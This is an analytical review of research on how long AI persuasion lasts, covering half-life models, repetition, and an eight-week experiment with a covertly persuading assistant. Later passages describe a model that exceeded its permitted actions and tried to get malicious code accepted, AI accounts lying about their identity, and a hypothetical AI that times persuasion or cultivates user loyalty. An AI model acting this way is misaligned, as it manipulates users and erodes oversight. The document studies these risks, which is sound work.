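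The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it produced 294 words per reply almost at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and around 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

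Participants in the policy experiments were contacted again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals five to ten months after discussing them. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among these participants, AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points on the day of the conversation to 1.5.

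On these figures, about 15% of AI's effect remained and about 5% of humans', but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that AI's persuasion fades more slowly. The 95% confidence intervals allow anywhere from 3% to 26% for AI and from nothing to 26% for humans. AI's effect may still be visible only because it started out larger.

The follow-up results should be treated with some caution. The researchers had registered their analysis of the main experiments in advance, but not this one. Participants had also held about four conversations each on average, mostly on different proposals, so some had talked with a persuader more than once.

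In a separate experiment on behaviour, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers handed out a new £1 and could not detect either effect, though the charity still had the money from the first round.

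### A fast loss and a slow remainder

A half-life is the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If an effect loses the same proportion every day, and a share *R* of it remains after a time *t*, then

half-life = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/*R*)

The middle of the 2025 range is 39% after 30 days, which gives 30 × 0.693 ÷ 0.942, or about 22 days. The 2026 result is about 15% after ten months, which gives a half-life of about 3.6 months. These are very different rates, and neither predicts the other measurement:

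| | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 39% | 15% |
| Predicted by a 22-day half-life | 39% | less than 0.01% |
| Predicted by a 3.6-month half-life | 83% | 15% |

Sampling error doesn't explain the mismatch. Even if the true effect at ten months were only 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, the half-life would still be about two months.

More probably, a large part of the effect disappears within weeks and a smaller part fades slowly or not at all. Two measurements are too few to tell whether the smaller part is permanent. The 39% left after a month may have kept shrinking, with a half-life of about six and a half months, to reach 15% nine months later. Or 15% may be permanent while the other 85% halves every 16 days. Both versions fit the measurements exactly, but after five years the first would leave almost nothing of a 12.9-point effect,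 while the second would leave 1.9 points. The difference would matter even more if people had many such conversations and the remainders added up.

This calculation combines results from studies that differ in much more than timing. The 2025 follow-up tested GPT-4o with various persuasive strategies on hundreds of issues. The 2026 experiments used six models, most of them newer, and instructed them to supply as much information as possible on ten issues that the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. Those differences could explain some of the apparent slowing.

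It would be better to follow the same people throughout. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, did this with a much weaker model, GPT-3.5, which argued about free trade and legal markets in kidneys. It reports that most of the attitude changes lasted a week. After seven weeks, only the conversations built on stories still had an effect, yet across all the conversations together, some change remained at eighteen weeks. This roughly fits a pattern in which part of the effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly.

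Some of the fast loss may come from people who were only being polite. After a quarter of an hour with a persistent advocate, someone may shift an answer a few points to be agreeable, then shift it back when nobody is arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that politeness can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. But it could explain some of the earlier loss, in which case sincere changes of mind fade more slowly than a 22-day half-life suggests.

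### Why some changes last longer

How fast persuasion fades seems to depend heavily on the type of belief. Warmth towards political opponents is at one extreme. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which American Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or discussed cats and dogs. A week later, most of the warmth added by the conversation about Republicans had gone, leaving about 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers).

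Conspiracy theories are at the other extreme, perhaps because they rest on factual claims that a good answer can refute. Someone who learns why a building fell the way it did has one less reason to suspect a plot, and may never hear the old reason again. Most newspapers, and probably most of the person's relatives, also reject the theory. By contrast, a person who has changed their mind about a tax goes back to a political party, a social media feed and friends who still hold the earlier view, as the prisoners released from China did. Results on conspiracy theories may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI could make people believe something that those around them reject.

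Two other experiments found no fading over two weeks, but they are weaker evidence than they sound. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether a reflective conversation with an AI makes people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. After two weeks, the measured effect was 102% of its original size, but the confidence interval runs from losing about half the effect to gaining about half. A 22-day half-life would mean a 36% loss after two weeks, which is well inside that range.

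In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong discuss immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, with a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards a harsher or milder judgement. When it pushed for harshness, ratings on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably hadn't noticed the pressure. Only 47 of them came back, and only 26 had discussed a case in which the chatbot argued for harshness, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fading of the effect.

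So far there is little sign that staying persuaded depends on remembering the evidence. Lin and colleagues asked participants what they recalled of their conversation about Harris or Trump, and those who remembered something did not keep significantly more of their change than those who remembered nothing. How closely people had followed election news made no clear difference either. In the Waterloo thesis, people with a vivid memory of the conversation had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People seem able to keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. That would make a later correction awkward, since a rebuttal has to address an argument the person no longer remembers.

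The usual explanation in psychology is that persuasion lasts longer when people weigh an argument carefully than when they accept it because it was fluent or there was a lot of it. An AI that sends 294 words in an instant gives its reader little chance to argue back, so by this reasoning its effects should fade faster than those of a debater who types slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for this difference and did not find it, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

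Some evidence from teaching points the other way. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook passage for correcting popular misconceptions. The dialogue worked better at first, but two months later it had lost much of its lead, while the textbook's smaller effect had held fairly steady. The paper suggests that conversation may have made the correction feel clear without making people think harder, or that the effect of any single lesson may fade and the larger effect had more room to shrink.

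Finally, measured retention depends on who answers the second survey. People who enjoyed the conversation or agreed with it may be more willing to return, which would make its effects look more durable than they are. Researchers can test this by assuming that everyone who dropped out went straight back to their original view. In the first conspiracy experiment, where 14% dropped out, this assumption cuts the effect from 16.8 points to 12.7. In the American election study, where 16% dropped out, it lowers retention from 34% to 25%.

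The 2026 follow-up lost more people. Nearly a third of the roughly 4,050 participants in the policy experiments did not return. Return rates were similar whether people had talked with an AI or a human, so the dropouts should not distort the comparison between the two, but they could distort the estimate of how much each effect faded. If the persuasion wore off completely among those who did not return, AI's remaining effect would be about 1.3 points rather than 1.9, or a tenth of its effect on the day of the conversation.

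## Does repeated persuasion last longer, or only reach higher?

An AI that stays in contact can repeat its persuasion before the previous round has worn off. Repetition might shift opinions further while contact lasts, with the larger effect fading just as quickly afterwards. Or each repetition might add a small change that fades slowly, and these changes might accumulate until they make up most of the effect. Only in the second case would repetition make persuasion much harder to undo once contact has ended.

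### If everything fades at one rate

In the simplest model, each dose (one conversation, say) adds *e* points to the effect, and a share *r* of the effect survives until the next dose. The effect stops growing when each dose only replaces what has faded since the last one. At that level, *L*, the surviving part *rL* plus the new dose *e* equals *L* again, so

*L* = *e* ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose each conversation moves people 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 39% of the effect remains after a month, the middle of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. With monthly conversations, the total effect would level off at about 16 points. Keeping 39% a month is the same as keeping 80% a week, so with weekly conversations it would level off at about 51 points. With daily conversations it would level off at 324 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

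The last figure is impossible on a 100-point scale, and 51 is hard to believe, since it would move someone who rated a policy at 30 up to 81. Both figures wrongly assume that the fiftieth conversation moves a person as far as the first did. One fix is to assume instead that each conversation closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 100. Someone at 50 has 50 points left to move, so if each conversation closes a fifth of the gap, the first still moves them 10 points but later ones move them less. The total shift then levels off at about 28 points with weekly conversations and about 44 with daily ones.

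In both versions, 39% of the effect remains a month after contact ends and 15% after two months, whether the person had one conversation or a thousand. A higher starting level makes the effect last only a little longer. The effect of a single conversation falls below 1 point after about 73 days. After years of weekly contact in the version without a ceiling, the effect is 51 points and takes about 125 days to fall below 1 point, less than two months longer than the single conversation's effect.

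### If part of each dose lingers

The follow-up studies of single conversations suggest that some of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades much more slowly. So suppose each conversation adds 8 points with a half-life of two weeks and 2 points with a half-life of one year. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match this pattern.

Two months after one dose, about 22% of the effect remains, and nearly all of that is the slow part. Now give the same person twelve doses, a month apart. The fast part hardly builds up, because less than a quarter of it survives from one month to the next, and it settles at about 10 points. The slow part keeps growing and reaches about 18. Most of the effect is now of the kind that lasts:

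| | Just after the last dose | Two months later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose | 10 points | 2.2 points (22%) | 1.0 point (10%) |
| Twelve monthly doses | 28 points | 16 points (58%) | 9 points (32%) |

After ten years of monthly doses the effect would be about 46 points, and 70% of it would remain two months after contact ended.

In this model, contact increases the share of the total effect that survives, even if the person doesn't take on a new identity, lose friends or make public commitments. This happens because contact changes the proportions of the effect's parts, while each part still fades as fast as it did after the first dose.

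But the model assumes that the slow parts add up, and they may not. A second conversation about the same tax might only remind someone of what the first one left behind. If so, the slow part would stay at 2 points however many doses there were. Twelve monthly doses would produce an effect of about 12 points, and two months later only 19% of it would remain, slightly less than after a single dose. The measurements from single conversations fit this case as well as the one with 58%. To find out whether repetition builds a lasting part, researchers have to vary the number of doses and measure the effect again after the doses have stopped.

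### Do doses add up?

Playing someone the same message repeatedly can make it less persuasive. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, played people a message one, three or five times in a row, then asked how far they agreed with it. The summary *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* describes the second of their two experiments, in which 193 students listened over headphones to a case for increasing university funding. Some heard that the increase would not raise tuition fees, others that it would cost them an extra $70 a quarter. In both groups, agreement was higher after three hearings than after one or five.

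The students also had three minutes to write down what they had been thinking. Their objections became rarer at first and then more common, while irrelevant thoughts kept increasing. Cacioppo and Petty argue that a few repetitions give people time to see the merits of an argument, but with more repetition they get bored or feel pressured and start looking for flaws in it.

This counts against the assumption that every exposure adds the same amount, but it doesn't show whether the effect fades, because the students gave their ratings straight away. The experiment is also a poor model of persuasion by an AI, which need not play the same recording five times. An AI can make the same case through a news story on Monday and a question about the user's rent on Thursday. Advertisers have long varied their advertisements to delay this kind of boredom.

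Familiarity can also make people less critical. Claypool and colleagues contrast Cacioppo and Petty's result with one from Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who had people read a message against government controls on industry up to five times. People analysed the message less when it was familiar. In an experiment with 845 people and five messages about climate change, So and Song found that the effect of repetition depended on the audience. Among people who already favoured what a message recommended, repetition made it more persuasive. Repetition would therefore be more useful to an AI trying to keep its existing supporters than to one trying to win over opponents.

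Experiments with chatbots have so far shown little build-up in persuasion over repeated conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same AI about the same subject, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each one, they rated how strongly they still held their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found no steady build-up. If the effects of each conversation had added up and 80% had survived each week, the total would have nearly tripled by the fourth conversation. Instead, people who were firmly convinced after the first session mostly stayed that way, and few moved from one end of the scale to the other. Yet many of the same people reported that the conversations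 had changed their opinions a fair amount. They may have overestimated the AI's influence, or they may have changed their minds about details while keeping their overall position.

This seems to favour a model in which later conversations add little. But the study had no group that went without AI conversations, and the first rating came after the first conversation, so the study could not detect any shift during that conversation. The AI also wasn't arguing for a particular side. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Talk2AI* that they gave it a hidden instruction to find fallacies in the person's arguments, while on-screen prompts encouraged people to challenge it in return. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four sessions. People who found the AI irritating had probably dropped out by then, as perhaps had people whose minds it changed in the first week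 and who saw no reason to continue.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an eight-week field experiment with a chatbot that argued covertly about economic policy. They, too, saw no clear growth in the effect across seven weekly surveys.

### Why the build-up is hard to see

Part of the difficulty in measuring whether persuasion accumulates is statistical. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to do this directly, using short news articles about legalising marijuana. In November 2017 they showed each American participant a Fox News article against legalisation, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later most of them read a second article, and a week after that they answered a final survey. In each round, half the participants could choose what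 to read and half could not.

To test whether two articles had a larger effect than one, the researchers needed people who could not choose what to read in either round. There were 1,192, split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 people in any one. The resulting estimate was so imprecise that it was nearly useless. Two Fox articles could have had more than five times the effect of one, or about five times the effect in the opposite direction.

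Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people an adequate experiment would need. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, they would need 36,439 people for the full design, or 12,146 for a simpler version with three groups. They think a second article probably adds less than the first, as the political scientist Matthew Levendusky had found with partisan editorials. The experiment would then have to be much larger, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. They conclude that researchers have learned nearly all they can about accumulation from experiments of this kind.

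Experiments with AI could use smaller samples than these. The samples are so large because one article has such a small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations for the Fox article. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot can easily have three times that effect, which would require only a ninth as many people. The three-group design would then need about 1,350, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000. A useful experiment would give some people one conversation and others several, with both groups finishing on the same day, and survey everyone two months later. It would need more than 1,350 people because much of the effect would have faded by then, but it still looks affordable.

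Reading the Fox article once had a surprisingly durable effect. Two weeks later, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations, no smaller than on the first day, though the margins of error are wide. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. Two later experiments, about breaking up large technology companies, showed the more familiar pattern of fading effects. An MSNBC video clip raised the number of companies that people wanted to break up by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 a week later.

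Baum and colleagues also describe earlier research in which an effect fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. That pattern requires more than one rate of fading, such as one part of the effect fading quickly and another slowly.

There is weak evidence from election advertising that the slow part builds up. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, the half-life of an advertisement's effect was about four days. If everything had faded at that rate and campaigns had advertised evenly over the last six weeks, about 70% of the effect on Election Day would have come from the final week. Since campaigns usually advertise more towards the end, the share should have been even higher. Yet researchers estimated it at only about half, and attributed the rest to the accumulated effect of earlier advertisements. Their figures are suggestive at best, because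 they come from a statistical model of voting and advertising by county rather than an experiment, but they fit a slow part that builds up better than they fit a single half-life.

### A month of CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed what people watched for a month, then let them return to their old habits. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, and hardly any of its rivals. As they told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they asked viewers to choose up to seven evening hours when they would be willing to watch CNN, whose coverage was much more critical of President Donald Trump. They then randomly chose which viewers to pay $15 an hour to watch. The paid viewers took surprise quizzes to confirm they were watching, and answered an average of 12.4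 of 15 questions correctly.

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a study of 763 participants who usually watched 14 hours of Fox a week. About 40% were in the paid group, which watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September, or about 23 hours in all.

Three days after the payments ended, the two groups differed on several questions that CNN and Fox had covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the CNN watchers were 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also felt slightly colder towards Trump. But they had not changed their party, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted that November.

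The researchers surveyed participants again in late November, two months after the payments stopped. Lempinen writes that the participants had almost completely returned to their former viewing habits and opinions. Kalla calls the later data inconclusive, though he agrees that many of the effects seem to have gone. The researchers' paper, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes, mentions some evidence that a few people kept watching CNN, but none of a large lasting change.

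The 23 hours of persuasion had little effect left after two months, which seems to support the simple model, but the experiment can't separate ordinary forgetting from the effect of what viewers saw after they stopped watching CNN. They had gone back to Fox, and an election had taken place whose result Trump was disputing. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite network constantly "replenishes" its viewers' beliefs. Fox's coverage may therefore have reversed the change in their opinions, much as the Nazis' broadcasts undid the effect of earlier ones.

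A month was also too short for a slow-fading part of the effect to build up much. With the invented half-lives used above, twenty weeknight doses over four weeks would leave about 30% of their effect two months later, compared with 22% for a single dose. On mail voting, 30% of the original difference would be about 2 percentage points. A difference that small could easily go undetected among the 727 people who answered the survey in November.

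A month of CNN changed some of these viewers' factual beliefs but not their party loyalty, and barely changed their attitudes to policing, race or climate change. This is weak evidence that years of Fox had built up a slow part of persuasion, because conservatives choose to watch Fox and many of them would have had the same loyalties without it.

### Booster doses

The closest thing to a direct test comes from psychologists who want people to resist misinformation. They "inoculate" people by warning them about a misleading claim in advance and showing them what is wrong with it. The protection fades, so they have tried inoculating people a second time.

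*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five such experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, some participants read a text about the scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate. Participants later saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of scientists accept the consensus. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the text, but the estimate rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read it.

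The benefit of a single reading was 0.74 standard deviations when the petition came immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Its half-life was about eight or nine days at first and about 47 days after that, which again fits an effect that fades partly fast and partly slowly.

Some participants read the text a second time on day 8. On day 29 their benefit was 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for people who had read it once. This does not establish that repetition made the benefit last longer, because the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and those who read the text twice had read it more recently, 21 days earlier instead of 29.

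The booster result doesn't show whether the second reading added to the effect of the first or merely replaced it with a more recent one. The measurements for a single reading imply a benefit of roughly 0.32 after 21 days, so the benefit on day 29 should have been about 0.32 if the second reading replaced the first, and about 0.60 if the two added up in full. The measured benefit is close to halfway between these figures, and its margin of error, from 0.29 to 0.66, includes both.

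The effect on memory was much clearer. Three weeks after the booster, people who had read the text twice scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on a multiple-choice test of its contents than people who had read it once. They were no more motivated to resist misinformation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that protection lasts mainly because people remember the lesson.

This seems to conflict with the election conversations, where people who remembered the discussion did not keep significantly more of their change, and with Cacioppo and Petty, who found no link between agreement and the number of arguments people recalled. The type of belief may explain the difference. In the climate experiment, people read about how far scientists agree and were then asked about exactly that, so remembering the text was almost the same as being persuaded by it. But someone can remember a conversation about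 a candidate without liking the candidate any more. Repetition may therefore be more likely to produce a lasting change in a factual belief, including a false one, than in a preference.

A second round of training doesn't reliably help even against misinformation. In another of the five experiments, people played *Bad News*, a game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by spreading it. The game improved their ability to spot misleading posts by 0.78 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but by only 0.24 after nine days. By day 29, the researchers could not establish an effect, with or without a booster.

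The most direct support for the idea that repetition makes persuasion last comes from an experiment by Johnson and Watkins (1971), *The effects of message repetitions on immediate and delayed attitude change*. People heard a persuasive message either once or five times, from a source with either high or low credibility, and had their attitudes measured immediately and again four weeks later. Repetition helped the change persist, as it would if repeated doses strengthened the slow part. However, this is a single laboratory study from half a century ago, and hearing one message five times is very different from a year of conversation.

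Repetition helped most when the source was credible. This puts campaign advertisements at a disadvantage, because most viewers know they are partisan. An assistant that has given someone a year of sound advice about their health and taxes starts from a much better position, provided it gets enough chances to bring up politics.

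## How much persuasion would an everyday assistant deliver?

Most requests give an assistant no natural reason to bring up politics. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up less than 6%. Velez and colleagues quote these figures from Anthropic to help explain the result of their experiment, in which an assistant secretly argued with its users for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds.

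### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built an assistant with web search, a voice mode and a daily news digest, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. People who already used another AI could provide a document describing their preferences, so the assistant had some information about them from the start. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

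Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

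Under its instructions, the assistant could add a sentence or two about basic income only if a conversation already touched on jobs, taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation. A second model checked each mention, and the system deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to connect with everyday concerns. Money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

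| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words about basic income in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The weekly surveys showed no build-up and no clear effect in any single week.

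### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments ensure the first step by paying people to sit through the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, instead tested that step by advertising on Meta's social networks, offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote the chatbot at least two messages.

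The assistant in the eight-week experiment already had people's attention, but it had few chances to persuade them. Each person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations, and basic income came up in about two of them. For 40% of the group, it never came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

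The rarity of these conversations explains less of the result than these figures suggest. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. So missed exposure accounts for a factor of two. Lower acceptance of the arguments mattered more, since the open conversation was still about five times as persuasive as the stealth ones were for people who had them.

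One likely reason is length, since a typical stealth conversation contained a quarter as many words on the subject. Timing may be another, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read about basic income weeks before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the last week. We would expect this pattern if each mention had a modest effect that mostly disappeared within days. But the researchers looked for it only afterwards, and people whose conversations kept offering openings may differ from the rest in other ways.

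In Tomaino's experiments, a partner believed to be an AI lost its persuasive advantage when participants received a message they could not answer. A remark about basic income at the end of a reply about rent is similar, because the user came to talk about rent. An assistant that persuades only in passing may therefore also lack much of what makes AI good at debate.

People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often an opening would arise, then compared the third with the most predicted openings, who went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, with the third with the fewest, who had 0.78. This test was too weak to show whether the effect builds up with repetition. An effect proportional to the number of conversations would have been about 0.05 SD in the top third and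 0.02 in the bottom third, a difference smaller than the margin of error within each third, which is roughly 0.06. The weekly surveys have a similar weakness, since two-thirds of the group had received no persuasion by the fifth week.

### When people were paid to discuss the subject

In an earlier test on the same platform, in late July, the researchers removed the first bottleneck by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A hidden instruction told the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version became 0.168 SD more favourable to social media. Covert persuasion can evidently work when the conversation is about the right subject, although this effect was less than half that of the open argument about basic income.

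Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 in surveys five to eight weeks after the first measurement, and 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants kept using the same assistant throughout, but the researchers had removed the hidden instruction at the end of July. Daily contact does not preserve an earlier persuasive effect unless the AI keeps returning to the subject, which proved very difficult with basic income.

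The change in one belief lasted better than the rest. For eight weeks, people who had heard the one-sided case agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. This fits evidence from other experiments that changes in factual beliefs can outlast changes in general attitudes. However, the researchers did not preregister this test, and the individual items are noisy.

### What users noticed

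In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Persuasion that blatant is easy to notice. The basic-income instruction was far subtler, but some users still sensed it. Compared with people whose assistant had no such instruction, the stealth group rated their assistant 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

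The stealth group's willingness to continue fell by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, while their opinions on basic income moved by 0.05. The hidden campaign seems to have reduced goodwill more than it increased agreement. But the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. Payment may have kept them in the study, so the experiment can't show how many would have left without it.

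Users would probably have liked the chatbot less if it had argued harder. People who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade than a separate group rated one that asked for their impressions of autumn. The researchers also took 437 messages that had led to a stealth mention and generated new replies under the open instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth version higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the open version raised basic income. A company that wants to persuade its customers therefore has to choose between a weak effect and an irritating product, at least while customers can easily switch to a rival.

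### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested one policy, using only a system prompt (standing instructions added to a finished model). A company could also train its model to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, such training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%. But skill at arguing adds little when the argument is two sentences long and comes up twice in two months. Increasing an effect of 0.034 SD by half would bring it to only about 0.05 SD.

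Participants had known the assistant for only four weeks before it began to argue with them, and they knew that the study might expose them to persuasive material. Both would tend to make the effect smaller than it might be after years of ordinary use. But the researchers also paid people to talk, picked an easy issue and steered everyone towards economics, which would tend to make the effect larger. Velez and colleagues expect stealth persuasion to achieve even less on a polarised issue.

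The researchers had also planned to survey everyone again four weeks after the final survey, but cancelled this because the stealth effect was so small, so the experiment didn't measure how quickly either effect faded. No figure exists for how long the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks lasts, but Chen and colleagues provide a rough guide for open persuasion. Their chatbot's arguments for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition kept 57% of their effect after five weeks.

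An AI with aims of its own could improve on the instruction by choosing when to persuade. It might avoid politics for months, then answer one request for advice on a decision the user was about to make. When the user asks for advice, the first bottleneck disappears and the second eases. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their actual spending, but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. A survey of beliefs, like the one on basic income, would have missed most of this influence.

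Advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same decisions about giving to charity whether they consulted an AI, a human or nobody. The AIs in the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues did change how much people gave, but their goal was to raise money, which may explain the difference.

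Sometimes an AI needs to persuade only one person to cause harm. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a model that exceeded its permitted actions during a cybersecurity test. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The average change of opinion across thousands of users is irrelevant to such an attempt.

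An AI could also work through several products at once. A news digest and a few suggested topics nearly doubled exposure to basic income in three weeks. An AI that chose someone's news, summarised their email and drafted their colleagues' reports would have many more chances to persuade that person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that also influences a politician's allies and constituents. The eight-week experiment can't test this because it changed only one assistant, not participants' friends, newspapers or other apps.

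An AI that seeks loyalty, rather than support for a policy, may only need its users to trust it and object to losing it. Every useful answer can help with that, whatever the topic. During the first four weeks, trust in the assistant rose by 0.15 points on the five-point scale, three times as far as eight weeks of stealth argument moved opinions on basic income. There was no comparison group without the assistant, so some of the rise may have come from dissatisfied people dropping out of the surveys. Trusting an assistant to plan a trip is also very different from wanting to protect it from a government.

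Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really benefits both of you and show them the evidence. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding such actions. It might save a small business thousands in tax, then truthfully mention that a proposed restriction would end the service. Support based on these benefits should weaken once they stop, but until then they give the owner a strong reason to oppose the restriction.

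### The dispute over missing effects

Political campaigns that used AI have shown little sign that it persuaded many people. Tadepalli looked for an effect in the 2026 midterms, where campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. A late swing caused by the advertisements should have favoured the Republicans, but polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Influence operations abroad have also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns using its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

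The election results are weak evidence. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. The Republicans might have lost by more without it, and a polling error of four percentage points would hide an effect of one. Tadepalli's figures on text-message canvassing are better evidence, because they measure the first bottleneck directly. In one campaign that used chatbots, 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or about two or three of every thousand contacted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

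Simon also thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing established views is harder still. Researchers had already expected effects to shrink outside experiments. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in ordinary use, and the median answer was 14%. The stealth effect on basic income was 9% of the effect of the open conversation, although that comparison is between two different kinds of persuasion.

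Linch accepts much of this but objects that experiments may also understate what AI can do, because researchers don't usually let it lie freely. The exception is an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. Linch thinks this dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI to seize power would also lie. The experiment is good evidence that AI can win acceptance outside a survey, but weak evidence about reception, because the people on that forum had asked for an argument.

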